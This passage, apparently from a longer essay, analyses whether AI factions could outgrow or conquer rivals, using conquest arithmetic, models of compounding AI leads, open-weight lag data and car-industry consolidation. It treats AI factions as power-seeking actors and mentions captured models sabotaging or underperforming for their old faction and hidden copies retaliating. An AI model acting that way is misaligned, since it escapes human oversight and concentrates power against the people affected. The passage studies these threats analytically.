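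A captured model could be harder to control than anything else a faction might seize. The thief could run it and gain its abilities at once, but the model might still pursue the rival's goals. It might deliberately work badly or help its old faction from inside. The thief could try to retrain it, but could not be sure the retraining had worked. Theft also differs from conquest in that the owner keeps its own copy, so theft can help a weaker faction catch up without removing the stronger one.

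Germany kept down the costs of administering occupied France by leaving the work to the French state, but it had to accept losing whatever farmers and officials managed to hide. An AI faction that put its own copies in charge of captured machines could see most of what the machines did, so the main administrative work left would be checking the copies.

These differences suggest that the gains from conquest would depend on what was captured. An attacker might be able to use nearly all the computing power of a data centre captured intact, but much less of a chip factory's capacity. It is uncertain how much of a rival's model the attacker could use. Farmland, taxpayers and other things that conquerors once valued could matter only if the attacker needed humans for something.

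### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula combines these costs. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of a real conflict.

*Expected gain = chance of victory × share surviving × share extractable × rival's size − cost*

The rival's size is its total value to the conqueror over the time the conqueror could hold it. Suppose two factions each have a size of 100. The attacker has a 70% chance of winning, 70% of the rival's resources survive the fighting, and the attacker loses 30 from fighting whether or not it wins.

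If the attacker can extract only 0.3 of what survives, a little below the share of French GDP that Germany took in 1941, the conquest brings in 14.7 on average, less than its cost of 30. If the attacker can fill captured data centres with its own copies and use 0.9 of what survives, the average return rises to 44.1, and the conquest pays. The break-even share is about 0.61, slightly more than Germany took from France even in 1943.

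The effect on the next war is larger than these averages suggest. With an extractable share of 0.3, an attacker that wins gains 21 and spends 30, so it ends with 91 instead of 100 and its remaining rivals face a weaker enemy. With a share of 0.9, it gains 63 and ends with 133, a third more than each remaining rival, so it will probably have a better chance of winning the next war. Raising the extractable share is therefore enough to turn negative feedback into positive feedback.

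| Case | Share surviving | Share extractable | Average return before cost | Attacker's size if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-style occupation | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.7 | 91 |
| Captured hardware runs the victor's copies | 0.7 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 133 |
| Loser destroys 80 per cent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 12.6 | 88 |

The loser can reverse the result again by destroying its own resources. If only 0.2 of them survive, the attacker's average return falls to 12.6, which is less than the attack's cost of 30. At an extractable share of 0.9, the loser has to destroy a little over half of its resources to make conquest unprofitable. But if a cyberattack reduced the cost of attack from 30 to 10, the loser would have to destroy more than 84 per cent.

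A faction must also be able to carry out the threat. If an attacker captures data centres in seconds, before their owner notices, they will survive intact. Automatic destruction would be faster, but it could go off by mistake, and an attacker could trigger it deliberately to ruin a rival it had no hope of absorbing. A losing faction might also prefer a negotiated surrender to destruction. In the example, an attacker sure of victory would gain 63 from an intact surrender and only 18 after destruction, so it could offer the loser up to 45 to leave everything in place. The loser would need a reason to trust the offer, which brings back the commitment problem.

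The threat of retaliation can deter an attacker even if it could keep everything it captures. Suppose that the defeated faction has a one-in-five chance of destroying the attacker afterwards, perhaps through hidden copies that control weapons or have access to the attacker's systems. The attacker runs this risk only if it wins, which has a probability of 0.7, and it would then have 133 to lose. The expected loss from retaliation is therefore 0.7 × 0.2 × 133, or about 18.6. Conquest at an extractable share of 0.9 then loses about 4.5 on average, instead of gaining 14.1. Hidden copies could thus provide some of the deterrence that a nuclear submarine does, but only if the attacker knows that they may exist and believes they would strike. Human governments with nuclear weapons would have more trouble deterring a faction, because its copies might be spread over many countries, including the governments'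 own, and leave no obvious target.

### Attacking without hope of profit

The formula covers attacks made for gain, but a faction that expects a rival to overtake it may attack even if it captures only wreckage. If there are only two factions, an attacker that wins a ruinous war shrinks from 100 to 88 but has no rival left, so it dominates whatever remains. If there are five of equal size, the same victory leaves it facing three that still have 100 each. The ability to destroy one's own resources therefore protects a balance among several factions better than a balance between two, provided that the bystanders do not join the attack.

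Humans' leverage would depend largely on which resources still require their cooperation. An AI faction that relied on engineers to run chip factories and repair power stations would have a reason to offer them good terms, because seizing the plants without their cooperation would yield little output. Robots able to do that work would remove this reason by raising the share of output a conqueror could extract. To keep their leverage, humans could try to ensure that critical plants continued to need people in several countries, as Brooks's dispersed car industry did. This would raise costs, and each faction would have an incentive to pay for robots before the others did.

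## Whether a lead in AI compounds or erodes

A country can pull ahead of its rivals without going to war with them. The United States passed Britain in the nineteenth century by growing faster. An AI leader could do the same to all its rivals at once, but only if being ahead speeds up its own growth by more than copying the leader speeds up theirs.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. If they start at 1 and 0.8, the larger will still be 1.25 times the size of the smaller after a century, although both will be about 19 times their original size.

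At present an economy cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. The researcher Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that this may change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. With AGI and capable robots, an economy could spend its extra output on machines that do the work, and those machines would produce more output to spend on further machines. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

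In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives what mathematicians call hyperbolic growth:

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

*Y₀* is the economy's starting output, *t* is the number of years, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. (This *k* is different from the yearly multiplier on a leader's advantage used earlier.) If *k* is 0.05, an economy of size 1 initially grows at 5 per cent a year and one of size 0.8 at 4 per cent.

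| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 3.33 | 6 |

The formula cannot hold through year 20, because it gives the larger economy infinite output then. Until that point, the smaller economy follows the same path five years later, reaching 1 in year 5 and 2 in year 15. The gap in output widens because the leader grows by more and more in each five-year period. If both economies eventually ran into the same limit, the smaller one would reach it five years after the larger and catch up. The lead is therefore permanent only if the leader uses it in the meantime, for instance to disarm its rival or to claim resources the rival would need.

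Davidson considers space the most important of these resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. If it could not, space might help a dominant country stay dominant but would not make a country dominant.

### Trade, dependence and copying

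Because countries trade, the unit that outgrows the others may be a trading bloc. Suppose that three factions hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent of world output, and that growth rates are proportional to size. If each keeps to itself, the leader grows a third faster than either rival. If the two rivals trade freely with each other, they grow as fast as a single economy with 60 per cent of world output and overtake the leader. But if one of them trades with the leader instead, their bloc has 70 per cent and the third faction falls behind. The rivals therefore face a choice between balancing against the leader and bandwagoning with it, even if no one has made a threat.

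Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter, and with its allies it already produces more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise could take the American share to about 70 per cent. (Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives a share of about 73 per cent. The share itself cannot rise eightfold from a quarter.)

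No country makes everything it needs, so a country that left world trade would produce less. Davidson imagines a break in which every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterward, and if output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten to leave in order to get terms that kept it ahead. The example relies on equal losses, which are doubtful if the leader's rivals control a bottleneck, such as the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

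Davidson finds it a more convincing objection that rivals can copy the leader. They can start from the leader's discoveries instead of having to make them independently. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of the model's performance that made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the output of any AI they can buy access to, and take apart any robot or chip they can obtain.

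To stop this, a government would have to prevent its companies from making very profitable sales. AI that can design machines is most valuable when combined with factories and workers, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads. American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation of robots there.

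He tentatively concludes that the leading country, probably the United States or China, could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He gives less weight to the worry that a successful bloc would set a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the others.

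Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that copying has always happened at human speed. If a leader's AIs made progress 100 times faster than people do now, a lead of six months would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart and understand it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rare once AIs had replaced the human researchers whom spies recruit. Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too, and that an imitator starts with more clues than an inventor. Kokotajlo agreed that this would hold if the imitators' AI were about as good as the leader's, but he did not expect them to have such AI in time.

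Diffusion can speed up a great deal and still fail to keep pace with the leader. Suppose human engineers would need two years to copy a product, and the leader advances at 100 times the present pace. If the imitator's AI also works 100 times as fast as people, copying takes about a week, and the leader gains two years' worth of ordinary progress in that time, just as it would today. If the imitator's AI works only 20 times as fast as people, copying takes about five weeks, and the leader gains ten years' worth.

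### Sytsma's model of compounding leads

Sytsma (2026) models the contest in more detail in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its gains feed back into growth so strongly that the gap keeps widening and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

The model follows two economies and three gaps between them: in the quality of their AI technology (*T*), in how widely they deploy it (*D*), and in the hardware they have to run it (*H*). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.7 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. With simpler letters than Sytsma's, and without the temporary head start that begins each contest, the yearly changes in the gaps are:

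*T′ = aT + β × min(D, H)*

*D′ = bD + ρT − τ × max(D − H, 0)*

*H′ = cH + μG*

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* describe how each gap would change by itself. If *a* is negative, the follower copies technology faster than the leader pulls away, and at −0.14 the gap would halve in about five years. If *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, as in an intelligence explosion.

The other terms connect the gaps to each other. Developers learn from using AI at scale (*β*), and better AI is worth using more widely (*ρ*). A shortage of hardware holds deployment back (*τ*), and income pays for more hardware (*μ*). The gap in income, *G*, equals *T + D* if hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly.

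When hardware is plentiful, a lead erodes if *a + b* is negative and *ab* is greater than *βρ*. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink fairly quickly by itself. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, *ab* is 0.04 and *βρ* is 0.01, and equal gaps in technology and deployment halve about every seven years. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, *βρ* is 0.81, and the gaps double about every year. The gaps are logarithms, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after about one year and sixteenfold after about two. A lead can therefore compound without an intelligence explosion, even while rivals are copying.

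A hardware shortage would soon interrupt growth like that, but it would not necessarily stop the leader from pulling further ahead. The leader can spend its extra income on chips, use them to deploy more AI, learn from the deployment and earn more. When investment responds quickly, this loop widens the gap if *βμ* is greater than *a(c + μ)*. With *a* and *c* at −0.2 and *β* at 0.9, *μ* has to exceed about 0.036. On Sytsma's scale, that means spending about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The model's values range from 0.3 per cent, which reflects worldwide spending on cloud computing in late 2025, to 10 per cent, which reflects a wartime mobilisation.

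### Why the simulation results are not probabilities

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations. The leader's initial head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Depending on these settings, the gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs and reached a hundredfold difference in income within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years. A longer head start made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

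These figures depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't the chances of each outcome. Sytsma drew *a* from a range between −0.30 and 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, so technology reinforced itself in about five draws out of eight. Given the ranges for the other numbers, a positive *a* always widens the gap, so at most about three runs in eight could have converged.

The top of the range is largely guesswork. Sytsma supposed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up would last as a gap between rivals. The last two figures are simplifying assumptions. Studies of how quickly research results lose their value provide better support for the bottom of the range.

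This choice largely determines the results. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*, meaning that technology reinforced itself. Roughly 78 per cent of all runs with a positive *a* reached that gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Lowering the chance of self-reinforcing technology to one in five, with nothing else changed, would reduce the expected share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap from 51 per cent to about 20 per cent.

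How much a follower can do depends on the same distinction. Sytsma took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and restarted them from the point where the leader's income was five times the follower's. In one version, full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and its building of new capacity. In the other, ecosystem containment, the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the income gap then stayed below a hundredfold until year 20.

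| Intervention | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Denial does badly against an intelligence explosion because even the strong version lowers *a* by only 0.06, which is seldom enough to turn a positive value negative. When it failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by a little over a year on average. Acting well before the fivefold gap raised its success rate to about a quarter. Denial looks much more effective without an explosion, but that result is based on only about 80 runs.

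The model also does not explain how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions. The follower would have to control something the leader needed. The model has only two economies, so it cannot test whether rivals would ally against the leader in time. It also assumes that AI systems stay under their owners' control and that catching up gets no easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if catching up did get easier, some gaps would settle at a very large size instead of widening for ever.

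Even a hundredfold gap in income would not necessarily let one state dominate another, since a much poorer state such as North Korea can deter attack with nuclear weapons. Sytsma likewise distinguishes having superior resources from being able to compel others.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models provide the best public evidence of how fast AI technology spreads. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. For each open-weight model it covers, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) checks how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index.

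On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on 4 November, and it grew because no better open-weight model appeared. Earlier releases had similar lags at launch, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

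The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability; its earlier estimate was three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, had put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

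The choice of test affects these estimates. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, whereas *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that it peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then narrowed to 2–3.5 months. The lag has usually been a matter of months, but it is unclear whether it is shrinking.

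The leading companies have been even closer to one another. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and Google, whose latest model scored 166, was closer to them than at any time since February. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Its 8-point lead over Google's October score equals the average gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones.

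These measurements are evidence against the idea that any lead in AI soon becomes impossible to overtake. But they cover only released models, and a company may have something better in private. They also reflect present conditions, in which the leaders sell access to their models and researchers move between companies. Davidson asks what would happen if a leader tried hard to stop others from copying it, which no leader has yet done on the scale he had in mind.

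Technology is also only one of Sytsma's three gaps. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The effect was visible in July 2026, when Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and that the company stopped taking new subscribers after three days. Publishing the model let other companies run it on their own hardware, which spread the technology further but left Moonshot with less control over who used it and who profited.

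Leaders may have advantages that copying does not remove. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could train them directly on user feedback, and stresses that revenue pays for further investment. These advantages correspond to *β* and *μ* in Sytsma's model. A follower that can copy the leader's previous model still lacks the leader's customers. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

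### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence of self-reinforcing progress comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

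The estimate relies mainly on an index of test scores, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

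Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. One year of faster progress at one company is a weak basis for such a forecast, especially since much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

METR's findings make an intelligence explosion more plausible, but they do not show that *a* is positive, because *a* describes the gap between rivals. If OpenAI and Google get as much help from their own AI systems as Anthropic does, all three will speed up and the gaps between them will not widen. METR mostly compared Anthropic with its own past. When it included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That could mean that Anthropic is gaining on the others, but METR suggests that Anthropic's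 earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests.

When progress accelerates, the same lag also represents more progress. At twice the old pace, 93 days covers what used to take about six months. A lag measured in months therefore cannot show whether a lead is compounding unless the leader's pace is also known.

Outsiders may find it increasingly hard to learn whether a lead is compounding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions slightly protect a lead, and they also make it harder for rivals and governments to judge its size. A faction that wanted to outgrow its rivals would have reason to conceal much more, because those rivals could still combine against it while it held less than half of the world's output.

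AI factions might also share much less than companies do now. They would have no employees for a rival to hire and no need to publish research, and they might keep their best systems for themselves. But they would still have to trade for whatever they could not make. Humans who controlled chip factories or power stations could demand a leading faction's technology as part of the price and pass it on to weaker factions so that they could keep competing. They would have to make that demand early, because a leader that expected to build its own factories within a year could refuse and wait.

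## What concentration in markets shows

Waltz compared states to competing firms, and many industries have consolidated much as Europe's states did. Dozens or hundreds of companies enter, most fail, and a few survivors supply nearly the whole market. Yet few industries end with a single firm, and some of the reasons for this may not apply to AI.

### How many firms become few

Chance alone can concentrate an industry. In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's expected rate of growth does not depend on its size. Suppose 16 equal firms each have an even chance of doubling or halving every decade. If the outcomes match the odds exactly, after four decades one firm will have doubled four times and hold 41 per cent of the market, and the top five will hold 82 per cent. This can happen even if no firm is better run and being ahead doesn't help a firm grow. A balance among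 states could also break down by chance, without any positive feedback. But the leader would be as likely as any other state to halve in the next decade, so its position would be insecure.

Real firms follow Gibrat's law only sometimes. *Size and The Growth of Firms* (1965) reports that earlier studies had supported the law up to the early 1950s, but that large firms then grew faster than small ones for a decade. *Systematic Differences* (2017) suggests that firms with lower costs may reliably outgrow their competitors while an industry is young, but that growth looks random for much of the industry's later history. If so, an early advantage in AI could matter more than the record of mature industries implies.

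Fixed costs favour large firms more directly. If the firms in a market together earn 60 a year after paying for production, and each has to spend 10 a year on design and equipment however much it sells, the market can support at most six equal firms. Learning has a similar effect, because a firm that has made many units can usually make the next one more cheaply. Some products also have network effects, meaning that they become more useful as more people use them. Most people want a telephone that connects them to everyone else's, so a network with most of the subscribers tends to attract the rest.

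The economist John Sutton pointed out in 1991 that firms often choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and that they spend more when there is more to win. Some industries therefore stay concentrated however large they become. If the market in the example tripled to 180 and the fixed cost stayed at 10, it could support 18 firms, but if each firm raised its spending to 30, it would still support only six. Firms cannot recover this money if they fail, so a newcomer has to risk as much as the established firms do.

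### The shakeout among American car makers

*The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper 2001) traces all 725 firms that began making cars for sale in the United States between 1895 and 1966. Sixty-nine entered in the first six years, and 82 in 1907. The number in business peaked at 272 in 1909, then fell in almost every year until only 9 were left in 1941, although the market had grown enormously. Only 15 firms entered after 1922. Ford and General Motors made 38 per cent of American cars in 1911 and more than 60 per cent by the 1920s. Together with Chrysler, they made more than 80 per cent after 1930.

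Mergers account for little of this decline. General Motors began in 1908 as a merger of several firms, but only about 6 per cent of all car makers left the industry by merging with another or selling themselves to one. Most of the others stopped making cars.

Klepper explains the shakeout with a model in which firms do research to reduce their costs. In simplified notation, a firm's average cost per car is

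*cost = c − a × g(r) + e*

where *c* is a cost common to all firms, *r* is what the firm spends on research, *a* is how productive its research is, and *e* is bad luck. The function *g* rises with spending, but ever more slowly. A saving of $10 per car is worth $10 million a year to a firm that makes a million cars, but only $100,000 to one that makes 10,000. Larger firms therefore spend more on research, earn more per car and grow faster. As they expand, prices fall until newcomers can no longer enter at a profit and the weakest firms have to leave. Ford's prices show how severe this pressure could be: according to EBSCO, the basic Model T cost $850 in 1908 and $265 by the early 1920s.

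The model assumes that every firm can copy every innovation for free one period after it appears. The large firms still win because each new head start is worth more to them. A lead can therefore grow even while rivals copy the leader, as in Sytsma's model.

*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, by Jovanovic and MacDonald, attributes shakeouts to single inventions that some firms fail to adopt. They studied American tyre makers, many of which went out of business in the 1920s, and traced the failures to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916. In such a shakeout, early entrants should have an advantage when they are young and lose it later. Klepper found the opposite among car makers. Early and late entrants failed at similar rates for about seven years, after which the early ones survived better. Different industries may well consolidate for different reasons. If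 AI resembles tyres more than cars, several developers could stay level for years, and then most of them could fail soon after one breakthrough.

### Why most industries stop at several firms

None of the three big car makers eliminated the other two, partly because large organisations are hard to run. As a company grows, its managers spend more time passing on information and checking that employees are acting in the company's interest, and at some point the cost of this work cancels out the savings from size.

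Customers also want different things, which lets small firms specialise. The number of American laser makers rose for about 35 years, largely because surgeons, manufacturers and researchers needed different kinds of laser. Then a new type of laser proved good enough for many of these uses, and about half the producers disappeared within a decade. General-purpose AI could have the same effect on specialised AI companies.

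Newcomers and new methods can undo a concentration that looks permanent. *From tail fins to hybrids* describes how Detroit's car makers lost nearly half of the market they had dominated in the five decades after the mid-1950s. Foreign producers entered with a different production system, and the quality of cars improved greatly. These rivals had grown strong in places the leaders did not control, much like the outside powers that helped preserve Europe's balance.

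Governments limit concentration too. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which refined most of the country's oil. Since 1914 American law has prohibited mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition".

### Whether AI would remove the limit on size

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argued that AI would remove most of the costs that keep companies from growing indefinitely. Companies have to monitor employees, who conceal their mistakes, compete for promotion and pursue their own interests. Copies of one AI would share the same goals and could tell one another the truth. All the copies could serve one person, so this would not require rivals to bargain, as the mergers of goals that Dai had described earlier would. Monopolies in different industries could then combine and supply one another at cost. Dai saw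 no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why one AI should not run everything. A country that put its whole economy under one AI might therefore outcompete those that refused.

If AI reduces these costs without eliminating them, the most productive size for a company may be much larger but still limited. Suppose that each tenfold increase in a company's size raises every worker's output by 10 units, but that each additional 100 workers lowers everyone's output by 1 unit because of meetings and supervision. Output per worker is then highest at about 430 workers. If AI cut the loss from coordination by 99 per cent, the best size would rise a hundredfold, to about 43,000. If AI eliminated the loss, output per worker would keep rising with size.

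Shared goals would probably not remove all the difficulty of running a large company. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying to Dai, recalled that the main difficulty of working in large companies had been understanding an enormous, complicated plan, and that conflicting goals had mattered little. Dai suggested that an AI company could split into divisions that ran almost like separate firms, with a chief executive who intervened only when coordination was worth the trouble. Shah worried that a division with no outside competitor might become inefficient and that nobody could replace it. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting goals were the larger problem. Dai was still somewhat unsure, and pointed out that many intellectuals had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets. Economists usually blame its failure partly on bad incentives and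 partly on the planners' lack of information, and shared goals would fix only the incentives.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, raised a different objection in the comments on *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing an article about extreme concentrations of power. Hadshar suspects that an economy run by copies of one system would be less inventive and that all its parts might fail at once. Hadshar also argues that, even if Dai is right about efficiency, power becomes extremely concentrated only if one actor's AI is also far better than everyone else's. If many countries had similar AI, each could reorganise its economy in the same way, so there would be no reason for any of them to pull ahead.

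This is convincing if the countries are also about the same size. But in Klepper's model, large firms outgrow small ones even though they all soon have the same technology. If economies of scale had no limit, a faction with twice its rival's resources could produce more cheaply using identical AI. A large gap in size could then have the same effect as a gap in quality. In a report for Forethought, Davidson considers a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

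### How concentrated AI development is

The most powerful AI developers have broadly similar amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five developers was using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate (millions) | 90 per cent range (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
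| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15 to 20 per cent, and their share was rising. If their combined share started at 20 per cent and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Such growth would require extraordinary revenue, though Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

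Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, so both depend on companies that also compete with them.

Whether the market for AI models is becoming more concentrated depends on the measure. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. The four largest firms still had 81 per cent. These shares are inferred from other data because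 sales volumes were not available for the paper. The paper calls the market "moderately concentrated" because it sets the threshold for high concentration at 2,500, but American authorities have used 1,800 since 2023.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Measured by dollars spent instead of the amount of text processed, however, concentration among the models' makers rose by 72 per cent. Cheap models may be handling much of the text while a few expensive ones earn most of the money. Concentration also varies by task. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that a small number of companies dominated translation, programming, and legal and health-related work on the same marketplace in 2025.

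Money is probably the better measure of who could outgrow whom, because it pays for the next model. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) asked whether the industry might be a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a leading model is very expensive, while running it costs comparatively little, and one model can serve many industries. Spending on computing power for leading systems had grown about threefold a year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, so this is Sutton's race between spending and market size, and Korinek and Vipra did not think anyone could tell which would grow faster.

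Network effects appear much weaker in AI than in social media, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. User data helps improve models but is not the main source of progress. Open models also make it easier to leave a supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that publicly reusable resources can reduce the work of switching to a competing model later.

Forecasts about this industry have quickly become outdated. In September 2023 Korinek and Vipra described a market that OpenAI led by a wide margin. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Yet in 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of a second for up to $15 billion a year. This fits Schweller's concept of bandwagoning for profit, since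 a weaker competitor was strengthening a stronger one in return for a share of its gains. By autumn 2026 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were at or very near the frontier, although others were a few months behind.

The evidence therefore fits a market with a few leaders better than one about to become a monopoly. It is less reassuring about what would happen if one developer's AI began to speed up its own research much more than its rivals' did.

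### What changes when no state stands above the competitors

Firms compete under a government that forbids them to destroy a rival's factories and can stop them from buying the rival. The car industry took three decades to shrink from 272 firms to 9 because the leading firms had to win customers. AI factions with no authority above them could attack a rival's data centres or merge without approval, so they could consolidate much faster.

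The law also protects leaders. Ford's rivals could not lawfully sabotage its assembly lines or agree to cut off its supplies, but weaker AI factions could do both to a leading faction. Without a state, a leader would face more danger while its rivals could still combine against it, but once it had beaten those rivals, it would have far more power over newcomers.

New firms often come from old ones. At least 145 of the 725 American car makers had a founder who had worked for or started another car maker, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. An AI faction whose copies stayed loyal would not produce rivals this way.

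A firm also has less to lose than a faction competing for power. When a car maker failed, its owners lost their investment and its workers looked for other jobs, so few people had a reason to fight to the end. A faction that expected to lose everything might prefer a ruinous war to an orderly exit.

While governments remain stronger than AI companies, they can block mergers and require owners of computing power to serve competing developers. But competition authorities count companies, so if hundreds of firms ran copies of the same model, the economy could look competitive even though a single AI faction did most of the economy's work. To preserve a balance of power, governments would also need to know how much of that work each model did.

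Customers can do well even with only a few suppliers. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that many observers thought the leading AI developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, because the models were close substitutes. Two or three AI factions might similarly offer humans good terms if they did not collude. But customers' bargaining power depends on being able to spend their money elsewhere, and on a state that stops suppliers from seizing it.

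## What simulations and formal models of state systems find

The contests among the Warring States and among Europe's great powers each happened only once, so the historical record cannot show how much of either outcome was luck. Researchers have tried to get around this by simulating systems of states on computers many times, under rules they can change.

### How a simulated state system works

Most of these simulations are agent-based models, in which many simple actors follow fixed rules. Each state owns one or more cells on a grid and draws resources from them. In every round, it compares its strength with its neighbours' and decides whether to attack. The chance of victory depends on the resources each side commits. The winner annexes land, which gives it more resources for the next round.

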